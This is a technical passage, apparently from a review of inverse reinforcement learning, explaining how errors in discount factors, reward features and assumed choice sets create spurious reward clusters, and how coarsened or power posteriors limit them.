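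The traveller would therefore make the same choices under the original reward and the altered one, but an analyst who plans with a discount factor of 0.91 would get different recommendations from the two rewards. In their proof, Skalse and Abate find two such rewards a distance of 1 apart, so any reward the analyst infers must be at least 0.5 away from one of them.

This is a worst-case result, because a single pair of rewards is enough to rule out a guarantee. The pair in the example needs enormous rewards that almost cancel. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this and suggest that analysts might avoid the problem by restricting the rewards they consider, provided the true reward is still included.

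The delay example has such a restriction, since only the two items give reward. If the analyst assumes γ₀ = 0.71 instead of 0.7, and everyone chooses at delays of one and five steps, the inferred values are 1.03 and 2.01, very close to the true values of 1 and 2. So the theorem doesn't show that small errors in γ usually matter. It also doesn't cover the number of clusters.

Large errors in the discount factor are easy to make, though. Abbring and Daljord (2018) write in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that researchers usually fix the discount factor at a plausible value such as 0.95, although estimates vary substantially between populations and kinds of choice. The right value also depends on the length of a time step. An analyst who takes 0.95 from a study with yearly steps and applies it to weekly data assumes that people value an outcome a year away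 about 7 percent as much as an immediate one.

### Estimating γ from choices

An analyst can't estimate γ from the same data if the reward can take any form. Abbring and Daljord trace this result in economics to a 1994 lemma by Rust and a 2002 proposition by Magnac and Thesmar. The result applies to dynamic discrete choice models, which resemble the Boltzmann model except that people also anticipate the random element in their own future choices.

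The argument is constructive. For any discount factor below 1, an analyst can find a reward that fits:

1. Pick one action as a reference and set its immediate reward to zero in every state.
2. Use the choice probabilities to work out how much each other action's value differs from the reference action's value.
3. Combine these differences with the assumed γ₀ and the transition probabilities to find the value of the reference action itself.
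4. Add the differences back to get the value of every other action, then subtract the discounted future. What remains is each action's immediate reward.

Each γ₀ leads to exactly one reward, and that reward fits the data perfectly. So if all demonstrators have the same γ and the same true reward in each state, a fully flexible reward function can compensate for any error in γ without adding types, but a reward function built from a few features usually can't.

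But a restricted reward also makes the error detectable. In the example with three delays, the log-odds of choosing the large item fall by 2.13 between one step and five, and by 0.56 between five steps and ten. The first drop is 3.8 times the second. With γ₀ = 0.95 the ratio would be about 1.0, regardless of β and the values of the items. Only a γ of 0.7 gives 3.8, so an analyst with enough data at all three delays could recover γ.

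This calculation assumes that the large item is worth the same to people when they get it, however long they waited. Economists call such an assumption an exclusion restriction: something changes what people can expect in the future without changing their immediate reward. Abbring and Daljord discuss several examples from applied work:

- **Petrol rewards.** Customers collect points when they buy petrol, and they buy more often as they approach the number needed for a reward. If points don't affect the immediate benefit of filling the tank, this acceleration is evidence about how much customers discount the reward.
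- **Medicare drug insurance.** In one set of data, patients paid 25 percent of additional costs until their yearly spending reached $2,510, and then paid everything up to $5,726. A completely short-sighted patient would cut back only after reaching the first threshold. Someone who looked ahead would start earlier if they were close to it late in the year.

The petrol example also shows how a wrong γ₀ could create a spurious type. If the analyst assumed γ₀ = 0, customers close to a reward would seem to like buying petrol more than other customers do.

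One exclusion restriction may still leave several possible values of γ. Abbring and Daljord construct a case in which both 0.34 and 0.95 fit the same choices. Someone may respond weakly to a change in their future because they care little about the future, or because the change matters little once they take later steps into account. The number of solutions is finite if one rules out values very close to 1. Some problems have only one solution. Deciding when to replace a bus engine is an example, because a replacement resets the mileage to zero whatever it was before.

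The restriction can also be wrong. Sometimes the analyst can tell from the data, because no γ satisfies it. In other cases a false restriction fits well but leads to the wrong γ, and the analyst can't detect the error from the data. For instance, if customers near a reward also happen to drive more, the analyst could interpret their need for petrol as patience.

### Reading short-sighted people as careless

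Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested what happens when an analyst treats a systematically biased demonstrator as merely noisy. They simulated several biases, including three forms of short-sightedness: a low γ, planning only a fixed number of steps ahead, and hyperbolic discounting, which reduces the value of rewards steeply over short delays and more gradually over long ones.

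They ran part of the study in 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible rewards. For every demonstrator, they computed the exact posterior over the rewards, using either the correct model of the bias or a Boltzmann model with β = 10. They scored each posterior by its log loss, which is lower when the true reward has a higher probability.

The Boltzmann model did far worse than the correct one, and in some cases worse than ignoring the demonstrations and keeping the prior. The choice of model mattered much more than which bias the demonstrator had. Similar harm occurred in a driving simulation.

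They use a small grid to show how short-sightedness leads to wrong inferences under the Boltzmann model. The grid has one reward near the bottom and another further away at the top. A person who plans at most four steps ahead notices only the bottom reward and walks towards it. A far-sighted person would do that only if the bottom reward were not much smaller than the top one, so an analyst who assumes far-sightedness concludes that it isn't. If the top reward is in fact much larger, and half the population plans far enough ahead to go there, a mixture could easily produce one type that prefers the top reward and another that prefers the bottom.

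In many cases, using the right kind of bias with the wrong parameter was much better than using the Boltzmann model. The analyst could even confuse two forms of short-sightedness, for example by assuming a low γ for someone who planned a fixed number of steps ahead, and still do significantly better than with the Boltzmann model.

This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem because Chan and colleagues averaged over a modest list of rewards. In the random environments, only three states carried any reward, and each reward had four possible values. The list included no huge rewards that nearly cancel. For an analyst with a small feature set, their experiments are probably a better guide than the theorem to the effect of a moderate error in γ.

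Short-sighted behaviour can reveal a lot about a demonstrator's reward when the analyst models it correctly. In the driving simulation, a car had to merge into traffic, and there were four possible rewards. With the correct model, the log loss was 0.69 for drivers who planned three steps ahead and 1.38 for those who planned seven. Treating all four rewards as equally likely would score about 1.38 too. The far-sighted drivers merged in much the same way whatever their reward was, but short-sighted drivers who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake. An analyst grouping drivers by reward would therefore learn more from the short-sighted ones, provided that the model included their short-sightedness.

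### When no discount factor is right

No value of γ describes hyperbolic discounting. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) multiplies the value of an outcome d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where a larger k means steeper discounting. With k = 1 and steps of one day, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. On day 30, the same person switches to the $100.

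With k = 1, the γ that gives the correct value is 0.50 for a one-step delay, 0.70 for five steps and 0.79 for ten. Suppose the analyst sets γ₀ to 0.7 and people again value the items at 1 and 2. With the small item fixed at 1, people with a one-step delay seem to value the large item at 1.43, those with five steps at 1.98 and those with ten at 6.4. Choosing a better γ₀ can't remove all these apparent differences, even though everyone in this population has the same reward and the same k.

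People who discount hyperbolically can also differ in how well they foresee their own changes of mind. In an example from Evans and colleagues, Alice, a "naive" planner, sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and gives in to temptation. Beth, a "sophisticated" planner, has similar preferences but foresees that she would give in too, so she takes a longer route and reaches the café. A mixture that assumes exponential discounting would probably separate them into a type who wants doughnuts and a type who wants vegetarian food.

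Evans and colleagues built a model that jointly infers a person's preferences, noise level and k, as well as whether the person is naive or sophisticated. They tested it on three trips by one person, who ended up at the doughnut shop twice and took the long route to the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. A version without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and could explain the café trip only as noise.

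Fifty people also judged the same three trips, and 54 percent of them thought the person preferred the café. Neither figure is far above one half, and the comparison shows only that the model's inferences are somewhat like those of human observers, who may be wrong too. Still, a method that clusters trajectories separately could assign this person's trips to two different types.

A correct discount function would remove spurious types like these, but it might not reveal what people should do to get what they want. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step after that has a reward of 30. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1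 at the start, so joining seems worthwhile. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so going home seems better.

The best policy for this person may or may not include exercising, depending on how "best" is defined. Skalse and Abate proved that when people discount in any way other than exponentially, their behaviour generally doesn't contain enough information about the reward to identify the optimal policy. This is true even with unlimited data and a correct behaviour model. An analyst could therefore count the types correctly and still be unable to identify the best policy for any of them.

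## Wrong or missing reward features

β and γ are single numbers, but the features are a longer list of assumptions, and an analyst can get them wrong in more ways. The analyst may record a feature in a form that doesn't match how people value it, or leave out something they respond to. A related error concerns the options: the analyst may assume that people turned down an option they never considered. As with β and γ, any of these can distort everyone's inferred reward, but extra clusters usually appear only when the distortion differs between demonstrators.

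### A feature with the wrong shape

Suppose a journey of t minutes costs everyone t²/20, so each extra minute is worse than the one before. The analyst's model is linear and gives every minute the same weight. People choose between a journey of t minutes and one of t + 2 minutes. The true cost of the two extra minutes is

((t + 2)² − t²) / 20 = (t + 1) / 5

or (t + 1)/10 per minute. People with journeys of about 10 minutes therefore act as if a minute costs 1.1, and people with journeys of about 40 minutes act as if it costs 4.1.

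Suppose people weigh these costs against a surcharge of 5 for the quicker journey, and everyone has a β of 0.5. The analyst knows β and fixes the weight on money at its true value of 1. Half the population has short journeys (t = 10) and pays the surcharge 20 percent of the time. The other half has long journeys (t = 40) and pays it 83 percent of the time. With ten choices from each person, adding a second type improves the fit by at least 1.4 nats per person, so a handful of people is enough to justify it. The analyst would report a patient type and a hurried type, even though everyone has the same reward. The second type would disappear if the model included t² as a feature.

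This error creates a cluster only if different people's choices fall on different parts of the curve. If everyone makes short and long journeys equally often, the best single type values a minute at 2.6 and predicts that people pay the surcharge 51 percent of the time on either journey. That fits the choices badly, but adding a second type doesn't improve the fit, however many journeys each person makes.

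The two groups don't have to be completely separate, though. Suppose half the people make 70 percent short journeys and the other half make 70 percent long ones. A second type improves the fit once each person has made seven journeys. With 100 journeys each, the improvement is at least 2.5 nats per person.

If journey lengths vary smoothly across the population, so does the apparent weight on time, and the mixture will split a continuous range into separate clusters. One check is to plot each cluster's weight on time against its members' average journey length. A steady rise suggests that the model has missed a nonlinear effect of journey time on reward.

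The two types may still be real, because long-distance travellers may mind each minute more. If the two groups' journey lengths don't overlap, a single quadratic cost and two linear costs fit equally well, and adding t² to the model could merge two real types. Observing both groups on journeys of intermediate length would distinguish these explanations. At t = 25, the quadratic cost implies that both groups pay the surcharge 52 percent of the time. If the groups have different linear costs, one will pay it 20 percent of the time and the other 83 percent.

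### Extra classes in growth curves and exams

Psychologists and education researchers have tested similar errors on simulated data, where they know the true number of groups. Much of this work concerns growth mixture models, which sort people by how a measurement changes over time, such as alcohol use from the teenage years to adulthood. *Distributional Assumptions of Growth Mixture Models* (Bauer and Curran, 2003) showed that such a model can find several classes in data from one group if the measurements aren't normally distributed. *Class enumeration false positive in skew-t family of continuous growth mixture models* (Guerra-Peña, García-Batista and colleagues, 2020) adds two conditions from Bauer and Curran's later work, a misspecified model and nonlinear relationships between variables, both of which apply to the travel-time example.

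Guerra-Peña and colleagues reused Bauer and Curran's simulated population. It contains one group, in which each person has five measurements that rise over time on average, and people vary in their starting level and rate of growth. The researchers made some of the data skewed and heavy-tailed, to a degree they describe as common in social science. They generated 500 data sets for each condition and compared a one-class model with a two-class model by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which charges ½ log n per parameter, much like the rough cost formula used earlier for a second type. With normal components, the BIC wrongly preferred two classes in the following shares of data sets:

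| People | Normal data | Skew 1, kurtosis 2 | Skew 1.6, kurtosis 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 percent | 68 percent | 32 percent |
| 200 | 9 percent | 9 percent | 15 percent |
| 800 | 3 percent | 15 percent | 41 percent |
| 3,200 | 0 percent | 86 percent | 100 percent |

The errors at 50 people are mostly a small-sample problem, since they are frequent even when the model is right. The last row is more relevant because it shows that, as the sample grows, the false class disappears under a correct model but becomes almost certain under a wrong one.

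The researchers then switched to skew-t components, which allow for both skew and heavy tails, and the false positive rate was 0 in every condition. This is encouraging because they had made the skewed data by transforming normal data, not by drawing from a skew-t distribution, so the new components only had to approximate the true distribution.

Correcting for only skew or only heavy tails worked less well. With 3,200 people, components that allowed for skew but not heavy tails gave a false second class in 27 percent of the moderately skewed data sets and 47 percent of the more skewed ones. Components that allowed for heavy tails but not skew gave a false second class 99 percent of the time at both levels of skew, although these models converged on fewer than half of the data sets. An analyst who fixes one part of the behaviour model and still finds several types therefore can't conclude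 that the types are real.

A component flexible enough to fit skewed data might also fit two real groups as one. Guerra-Peña and colleagues simulated only one group, so they couldn't measure that risk, and they recommend further work on it. They also analysed the reading scores of 3,856 American children, where the true number of groups is unknown. The model with the best BIC had four classes with skew-t components, five with normal components and six with each of the other two component types.

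*A Monte Carlo evaluation of growth mixture modeling* (Shader and Beauchaine, 2021) reports a much larger simulation, with 1,955 combinations of conditions and 1,000 data sets for each. It also found that the method often split a single skewed group. But when the data came from two, three or four real groups, the method often found too few unless conditions were favourable. With two groups, it performed well only if one of them grew steeply. So a method that finds too many clusters in one data set may still miss small real groups in another.

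The single-group experiments in these two studies are close to the experiment that reward clustering needs, because they use one true group and vary the error in the component model. But the data are continuous measurements rather than choices, and the researchers chose the number of classes with fit statistics and likelihood-ratio tests instead of a Dirichlet process. Guerra-Peña and colleagues also compared only one class with two, so their simulations can't show how many extra classes a large sample would produce.

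Exam data are more like choices. In the Rasch model, the log-odds that a student answers a question correctly equal the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. A mixture Rasch model lets the difficulties differ between classes of students, and researchers use it to find groups who approach a test in different ways. The two-parameter model also multiplies the difference between ability and difficulty by each question's discrimination. Discrimination plays the same role as β in the Boltzmann rule, so the Rasch model resembles a choice model that assumes the same β for every question.

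A wrong assumption about discrimination can create spurious classes. Suppose two questions both have a difficulty of 0, but their discriminations are 0.5 and 2. A student with an ability of −1 answers the first correctly 38 percent of the time and the second 12 percent, while a student with an ability of 1 does so 62 and 88 percent of the time. The Rasch model, which assumes equal discrimination, fits the weaker student only if the second question is 1.5 units harder than the first, and the stronger student only if it is 1.5 units easier. Fitting both therefore takes two classes with different difficulties. If all students had the same ability, one set of difficulties would fit them all.

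Alexeev, Templin and Cohen (2011) found this effect in simulations reported in *Spurious Latent Classes in the Mixture Rasch Model*. When they fitted a mixture Rasch model to data from a one-class, two-parameter model, they needed more than one class. They had begun with data from a real statewide test, which the original analysts had fitted with a three-parameter model. Using the mixture Rasch model, they found classes in these data that they could explain, but they suspected that the classes appeared because the model was too simple. A plausible explanation for each cluster isn't evidence that the clusters are real.

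*Robustness of Mixture IRT Models to Violations of Latent Normality* (Sen, 2014) examined a different error by generating test data for one class of students whose abilities didn't follow the normal distribution that the mixture models assumed. The mixture Rasch model produced spurious classes when abilities were uniform or had two peaks, while mixtures based on the two- and three-parameter models were more robust. Extra parameters can therefore protect against an error they weren't designed to correct. As in the growth studies, the error was in how the model describes variation between people. Reward mixtures make a particularly strong assumption about this variation, namely that everyone in a cluster has exactly the same weights.

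### A missing feature

Suppose the analyst's model treats travel time correctly, but some of the fast roads have tolls that the analyst hasn't recorded. Drivers who want to avoid the tolls take a slower road. Because the model leaves out tolls, it underestimates how much these drivers mind the extra time.

If all drivers face the same mix of free and tolled roads, the analyst will usually find one type, with too low a weight on time. If instead some drivers live beside a free motorway and others can save time only by crossing a tolled bridge, the second group will look unhurried, or even fond of long drives, and is likely to form its own cluster. Separate clusters can also form on a single road if half the drivers have employers who refund the toll. A missing feature creates clusters when its link with the recorded features varies between people, or when it affects only some of them.

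The missing feature can also lead the analyst to misdescribe real types. If all the drivers use the same roads but some care much more about money than others, the population contains different types. The analyst may find them, but would describe them as differing in how much they mind time on the road. Recording the toll would correct this description without changing the number of types. These types aren't spurious by the definition used here.

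An analyst can sometimes correct for a missing feature without knowing what it is. Adding a feature that equals 1 for the bridge and 0 for every other road would let the model give the bridge a fixed penalty, which would account for the toll. But if the bridge drivers really are less hurried, the new feature could also absorb that difference, much as adding t² could in the earlier example.

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning From Human–Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues tried to detect such gaps automatically by having a robot estimate β along with the reward. The estimated β is high if some reward built from the robot's features makes the person's action nearly the best one available. Otherwise β is low, and the robot changes its beliefs only slightly. For instance, if someone pushes the robot's arm away from a laptop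 but the robot has no feature for distance to the laptop, the push looks like a mistake under every reward, and the robot largely ignores it.

This is a sensible way to protect a robot from learning the wrong reward from one person, but Bobu and colleagues didn't use it to group people. It would help with only some of the drivers above. The estimated β would fall for those who use both free and tolled roads, because they hurry on one and not on the other, and no single weight on time can explain that. But a driver who faces only the tolled bridge and always avoids it behaves exactly like someone who enjoys long drives. Unless the analyst rules out such a taste, the estimated β stays high, and the method doesn't detect the drivers most likely to form a spurious type.

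A low β is also ambiguous because, as Hess and Train's definition of scale implies, it may reflect something the analyst didn't record rather than carelessness. Asking people to repeat the same choice can help distinguish the two, since a careless person will often change their answer, whereas someone responding to an unrecorded feature will tend to repeat it.

### Ignoring a feature and caring little about it

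The person making the choice may also ignore a feature. Economists call this attribute non-attendance and usually look for it with a latent class model in which each feature has two possible weights, one estimated and the other fixed at zero. The model also estimates the share of people with each weight, and many researchers have interpreted the share at zero as the proportion who ignore the feature. One earlier study estimated that 90 percent of people ignored cost.

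Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues (2013), in *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much*, argued that these shares are misleading. If people's weights vary continuously and the model offers only two values, those who care a little have to go somewhere, and many will end up at zero. The researchers tested this on three surveys in which people chose between journeys or flights. They compared the usual model with one that also has a class at zero but lets the other weights follow a continuous distribution. The estimated share of people who ignored the fare fell in all three:

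| Survey | People | Usual model | With continuous variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK rail and bus commuters | 368 | 44 percent | 0 percent |
| UK rail commuters | 996 | 39 percent | 16 percent |
| Airline passengers | 915 | 25 percent | 9 percent |

Another model left both weights free. In the first survey, 52 percent of people had a weight on the fare that was about one-fourteenth of everyone else's but clearly different from zero, so they did care about the price, though not much.

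The share of people who ignored a feature didn't always fall sharply. Among the UK rail commuters, the share who ignored free wifi fell only from 94 to 80 percent, which Hess and colleagues find believable because many travellers have no use for wifi.

A model with only continuous variation and no class at zero fitted better than the usual model in every survey, by 142 to 165 nats in total, with the same number of parameters. It also fitted better than the model with two free weights per feature, which has more parameters. This suggests that most of these travellers differ by degree and don't fall into a few distinct types.

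The true share of people who ignored the fare is unknown, and the result depends partly on the researchers' choice of a lognormal distribution, which places many people close to zero and so may hide some who did ignore the fare. The researchers acknowledge that their estimates may still mix the two groups.

A Dirichlet process mixture doesn't fix any weight at zero, so it is closer to the model with two free weights, but it still has to divide a continuous range of tastes into clusters. People in different clusters do have different rewards, so the clusters wouldn't be spurious in the sense used here. It would be a mistake, though, to describe one cluster as people who don't care about price, or to treat the number of clusters as the number of kinds of people.

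### Options people never considered

Reward inference depends on what a person could have chosen as well as on what they chose. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper pack that contains more. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

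Suppose all shoppers in the example value the cheap pack 1 unit more than the flashy one and have a β of 1, so anyone who sees both buys the cheap pack 73 percent of the time. Now suppose each shopper overlooks the cheap pack on a random half of their visits. Each then buys it 37 percent of the time, and the analyst correctly finds one type but wrongly infers that it slightly prefers the flashy pack.

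Suppose instead that half the shoppers use a branch that keeps the cheap pack on a low shelf, where they never see it, so they always buy the flashy pack. With ten purchases from each shopper, adding a second type with a strong taste for flashy packaging improves the fit by nearly 3 nats per shopper. The analyst would find two groups with opposite preferences, although the only difference is where one branch shelves the cheap pack. This error arises only when people differ in which options they notice or can use. It is also harder to recognise than the error from unequal β, which leaves the order of preference unchanged.

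Freedman and colleagues tested wrong choice sets in four 20 × 20 gridworlds containing lava and a goal. A simulated person gave the best demonstration in their choice set. A robot observed this demonstration but not the person's other options, and inferred the reward by assuming a different choice set. Freedman and colleagues excluded cases where the demonstration fell outside the robot's assumed set, since the robot could then detect that its assumption was wrong.

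They sorted the errors by whether the person had access to the best option in either set, and by how the robot's assumed set compared with the true one. Regret in the next table is the reward lost by planning with the robot's inference instead of the inference from the correct choice set. Negative regret means the error happened to help.

| Could the person choose the best option? | Robot's assumed set | Mean regret |
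|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too small | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too large | −0.04 |
| Yes | Partly overlapping | −0.001 |
| No | Too large | 0.23 |
| No | Partly overlapping | 2.06 |

The median regret was 0 in every row, so the averages depend on a minority of bad cases. The worst case, in the last row, had a regret of 24.7. In that row, the person's choice can be the best option they had but the worst in the robot's set. In one example, the person could choose only between two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's set contained several shorter routes with less lava, so the robot inferred that the person wanted a long walk through lava.

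The researchers also proved that the average regret is zero under two conditions: the person would choose the same option from either set, and either set in a pair is equally likely to be the true one. Swapping the true and assumed sets then turns any loss into an equal gain. For counting types, the first condition matters more. If people always choose their best option and it is the same in every set, differences between their choice sets don't affect the data and can't create clusters. The risk of spurious types comes from people who can't reach, or don't notice, the option they would have preferred.

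People may also misunderstand what they are allowed to do. In another experiment, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because "goal" can suggest the end of a task. The robot treated the goal as one feature among several and assumed that the person had rejected a route that avoided the lava altogether. Its regret was 0.67. If only half the demonstrators in a real study read the instructions this way, a mixture could divide the group into people who mind lava and people who don't.

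Freedman and colleagues studied one simulated person at a time, so their results concern the inferred reward, not the number of clusters. They suggest that robot designers err towards assuming a large choice set, because that makes the worst errors less likely. This advice is riskier for an analyst counting types. In the peanut example, the analyst assumed a larger choice set than half the shoppers had, and that was enough to produce the second type.

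## Power posteriors and the coarsened posterior

Analysts often suspect that a behaviour model's β₀, γ₀ or features are slightly wrong without knowing how to fix them. One option is to keep the model but give the data less weight, so that small departures from the model no longer justify extra types. A power posterior does this by raising the likelihood to a power ζ between 0 and 1, so each person's choices add only a fraction ζ of their usual log-likelihood.

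In *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, Miller and Dunson (2019) derived a formula for ζ from a different starting point, which they call the coarsened posterior.

### Conditioning on data that are only close

Miller and Dunson assume that the model generated an unseen, idealised data set, and that the observed data are a slightly distorted version of it. For the walkers, the idealised data are the choices they would have made if they had all followed the Boltzmann rule with the analyst's β₀ and γ₀. The coarsened posterior conditions on the idealised data lying within some distance R of the observed data, whereas an ordinary posterior conditions on the two being identical.

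Analysts rarely know how large the distortion is, so R has its own prior, an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. If the distance is the KL divergence, a coarsening parameter α of 100 allows for a misfit of about 0.01 nats per person. (This α is unrelated to the concentration parameter κ.)

The derivation of the power has three steps:

1. The coarsened posterior is proportional to the prior times the probability that data generated with reward weights θ fall within R of the observed data. An exponential R exceeds a distance d with probability exp(−αd), so this is the average of exp(−αd) over all the data sets the model could generate.
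2. In a large sample of size n, data generated with θ closely match the model's distribution. The distance is then roughly the KL divergence between the observed distribution and the model's. The part of it that doesn't depend on θ cancels, which leaves the ordinary likelihood raised to the power α/n.
3. In a small sample, α/n can exceed 1, which would give the data too much weight. The second step ignored sampling variation. Generated data scatter around the model's distribution with a variance proportional to 1/n, and the tolerance adds a variance proportional to 1/α. Both are roughly normal, so the variances add up, and the data count as 1/(1/n + 1/α) observations instead of n.

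Dividing that number by n gives the power:

ζ = 1 / (1 + n/α)

The product nζ is the effective sample size. With α = 100, it never exceeds 100. A sample of 20 counts as 17, a sample of 100 as 50, and a sample of 10,000 as 99.

The third step assumes a finite number of possible observations, each common enough for its share of the sample to be roughly normally distributed. Ten choices at one junction can meet this condition because they give only eleven possible totals. A 40-step gridworld trajectory can't, since almost every possible sequence of actions is missing from the data, so the formula is only a heuristic there. *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening* (Miller and Dunson, 2015), the first version of the paper, acknowledges the same limitation for continuous measurements.

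Both versions include a simple example. Researchers want to know whether an experiment succeeds exactly 50 percent of the time, but a small flaw in the data has shifted the rate to 51 percent. After 50,000 trials at that rate, an ordinary posterior gives the 50 percent hypothesis a probability below 1 percent. The researchers can set α to 1,250 to tolerate shifts of about two percentage points. The probability then settles at about 96 percent as they run more trials. If the observed rate were 56 percent, well outside the tolerance, it would settle at about 0.3 percent.

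### Why the cap limits the number of types

In the earlier comparison of gains and costs, a second type paid for itself when the total gain in log-likelihood, M × g, exceeded a cost of ((D + 1)/2) × log M. A power posterior replaces M with Mζ on both sides. Since Mζ never exceeds α, the gain and the cost both stop growing. In a large population, a second type appears only if

α × g > ((D + 1) / 2) × log α

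The break-even sample sizes in the earlier table are therefore also break-even values of α. With one reward weight and a gain of 0.01 nats per person, the posterior starts to favor a second type at 650 people. Any α well below 650 prevents this, even in a population of a million.

Changing the prior can't achieve this. Miller and Dunson point out that the likelihood overwhelms any fixed prior as the sample grows, so a prior that favors fewer clusters only delays the extra ones.

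The cap also doesn't remove the small clusters that a Dirichlet process produces even when the model is correct. Miller and Dunson see tiny extra clusters in their results and count only clusters with more than 2 percent of the data.

### Tests with known groups

The 2015 version includes an experiment with two equal groups of measurements, each with a skewed distribution. The researchers fitted a mixture of normal distributions with a prior on the number of components. They chose α = 100 because a person looking at 100 of the measurements can see two groups but can't tell that their shapes aren't normal. They drew five data sets at each of five sample sizes between 20 and 10,000.

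The ordinary posterior added components as the sample grew. With 10,000 measurements, a typical draw followed the data closely but split the two groups into several pieces. The coarsened posterior strongly favoured two components however large the sample became. A typical draw from it fitted the data less well but showed the location and spread of each group.

In another test in the 2015 version, the model had the wrong shape for a feature, as in the earlier travel time example. The outcome depended on one variable x through x + x²/16, and four other variables were strongly correlated with x. A linear model can't represent the squared term, so as the sample grew to 50,000, the ordinary posterior included the other variables to compensate. With α = 50, the coarsened posterior favoured the correct two coefficients, one for x and one for a constant. The researchers say they "cheated" by using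 the true size of the error to set α.

They also analysed the velocities of 4,215 galaxies in the Shapley supercluster, where nobody knows the correct number of groups. The histogram shows three or four large groups. Values of α between about 100 and 500 gave components that matched these groups well, while the ordinary posterior split them into many fragments. Varying α is useful for exploring data because larger values reveal finer structure, but the number of groups then depends on a setting the analyst chooses.

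The published version replaced these two mixture examples with others. One is a test on data from flow cytometry, a technique that measures several properties of thousands of individual blood cells. Biologists want to sort the cells into populations, whose distributions aren't normal. The researchers took twelve data sets that experts had sorted by hand. On six of them, an α of 200 best reproduced the experts' groups. The researchers then tested that value on the other six, using the F-measure, which is 1 when the agreement with the experts is perfect.

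| Data set | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary posterior | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Coarsened, α = 200 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

In data set 10, the experts found three populations among 23,377 cells. The ordinary posterior typically had 13 clusters that each held more than 2 percent of the cells. With α = 200, ζ was 0.0085, so each cell counted as less than a hundredth of an observation. The coarsened clusters then matched the experts' populations almost exactly.

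This is the strongest evidence for the method on real data, but the conditions were favourable because the researchers could tune α on similar data sets with known answers. An analyst who studies people can't do this, because nobody has a set of populations whose true reward types are known. Even after tuning, α = 200 wasn't right for every data set. Raising it to 500 improved the score on data set 7 from 0.67 to 0.94.

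### Choosing α without known answers

When the correct answer is unknown, Miller and Dunson recommend using a calibration curve to choose α. The analyst fits the model at many values of α, from near zero to infinity, and for each fit records the average log-likelihood of the data and the average number of clusters with more than 2 percent of the data. Plotting log-likelihood against the number of clusters often gives a curve that rises steeply and then bends sharply. The analyst picks an α near the bend, because beyond it extra clusters improve the fit only slightly.

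They tried this on simulated mixtures of two and four normal groups whose distributions had small random bumps. With 10,000 observations, the curve was near its bend for α between about 800 and 1,000 with two groups, and between about 800 and 2,000 with four. They used 800 and 2,000. On new data sets of 200 to 20,000 observations, the coarsened posterior strongly supported the correct number of non-negligible clusters at every size, while the ordinary posterior tended to add more clusters as the sample grew.

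The curve doesn't always bend. In the success-rate example, it has no bend when the true rate is 75 percent, because no simple explanation comes close to fitting. Miller and Dunson then recommend an infinite α, which means no coarsening, arguing that a small distortion can't plausibly explain such a large gap. This is sensible if large gaps reflect real structure. But when a wrong behaviour model causes the gap, an analyst who follows this advice will keep the spurious type.

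Another way to set α is to estimate how many people an analyst would need in the sample to detect the expected misfit. If the analyst thinks they couldn't detect it with 500, α = 500 is a reasonable choice. The analyst can also report the results for a range of values of α.

Choosing the power that best predicts new data probably won't help. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, proved that the power has almost no effect on predictions once the sample is moderately large, provided the posterior concentrates around one set of parameters. Their theorem allows the power to shrink as the sample grows, but only if the effective sample size still increases without limit. The coarsened posterior caps the effective sample size at α, so the theorem doesn't cover it, and a small α can make predictions noticeably worse. Even so, predictive accuracy is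 a poor guide to choosing α, because spurious types help to predict what people will do, and an analyst who relies on it will tend to reintroduce them.

### Powers that don't shrink

The formula for ζ matters because it makes the power fall towards zero as the sample grows. Many other researchers use a fixed power, such as 0.5. *Power Posteriors Do Not Reliably Learn the Number of Components* (Cai, Campbell and Broderick, 2020) proves that a fixed power doesn't stop the number of components from growing in a finite mixture with slightly wrong components. It proves the same for a power that changes with the sample size but approaches a constant above zero.

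A fixed power only delays the problem. With ζ = 0.1, the effective sample size is a tenth of the real one but still grows with it, so the second type needs 6,500 people to appear instead of the 650 it needed under an ordinary posterior. A power that shrinks too slowly has the same weakness. If ζ were 1/√n, a sample of 10,000 would count as 100 and a sample of a million as 1,000, so the total gain from an extra cluster would eventually exceed the penalty for adding it. The effective sample size has to stay below some limit, as it does in the coarsened posterior.

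The proof doesn't cover coarsening, and Cai and colleagues leave open in their longer paper how their results relate to it. Like the theorem for the ordinary posterior, the proof also doesn't apply to many choice data sets. In those data sets, misfit can require only a limited number of types, but a fixed power would still let the number of types rise towards that limit.

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, learned the power from the data. Their example resembles a population with unequal β. Half of their data points lay exactly on a flat line and half scattered around it, but the model assumed equal noise everywhere. Although the correct curve was the simplest one available, the ordinary posterior moved to more and more complicated curves as the sample grew, and its predictions were poor.

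Their remedy, SafeBayes, chooses the power by testing how well the posterior predicts each data point from the earlier ones. With 100 data points and polynomials of up to degree 50, it chose a power of about 0.4 and predicted very well. This is consistent with McLatchie's theorem, because SafeBayes chooses a low power only when the ordinary posterior stays spread over many different explanations, and the theorem assumes that it doesn't.

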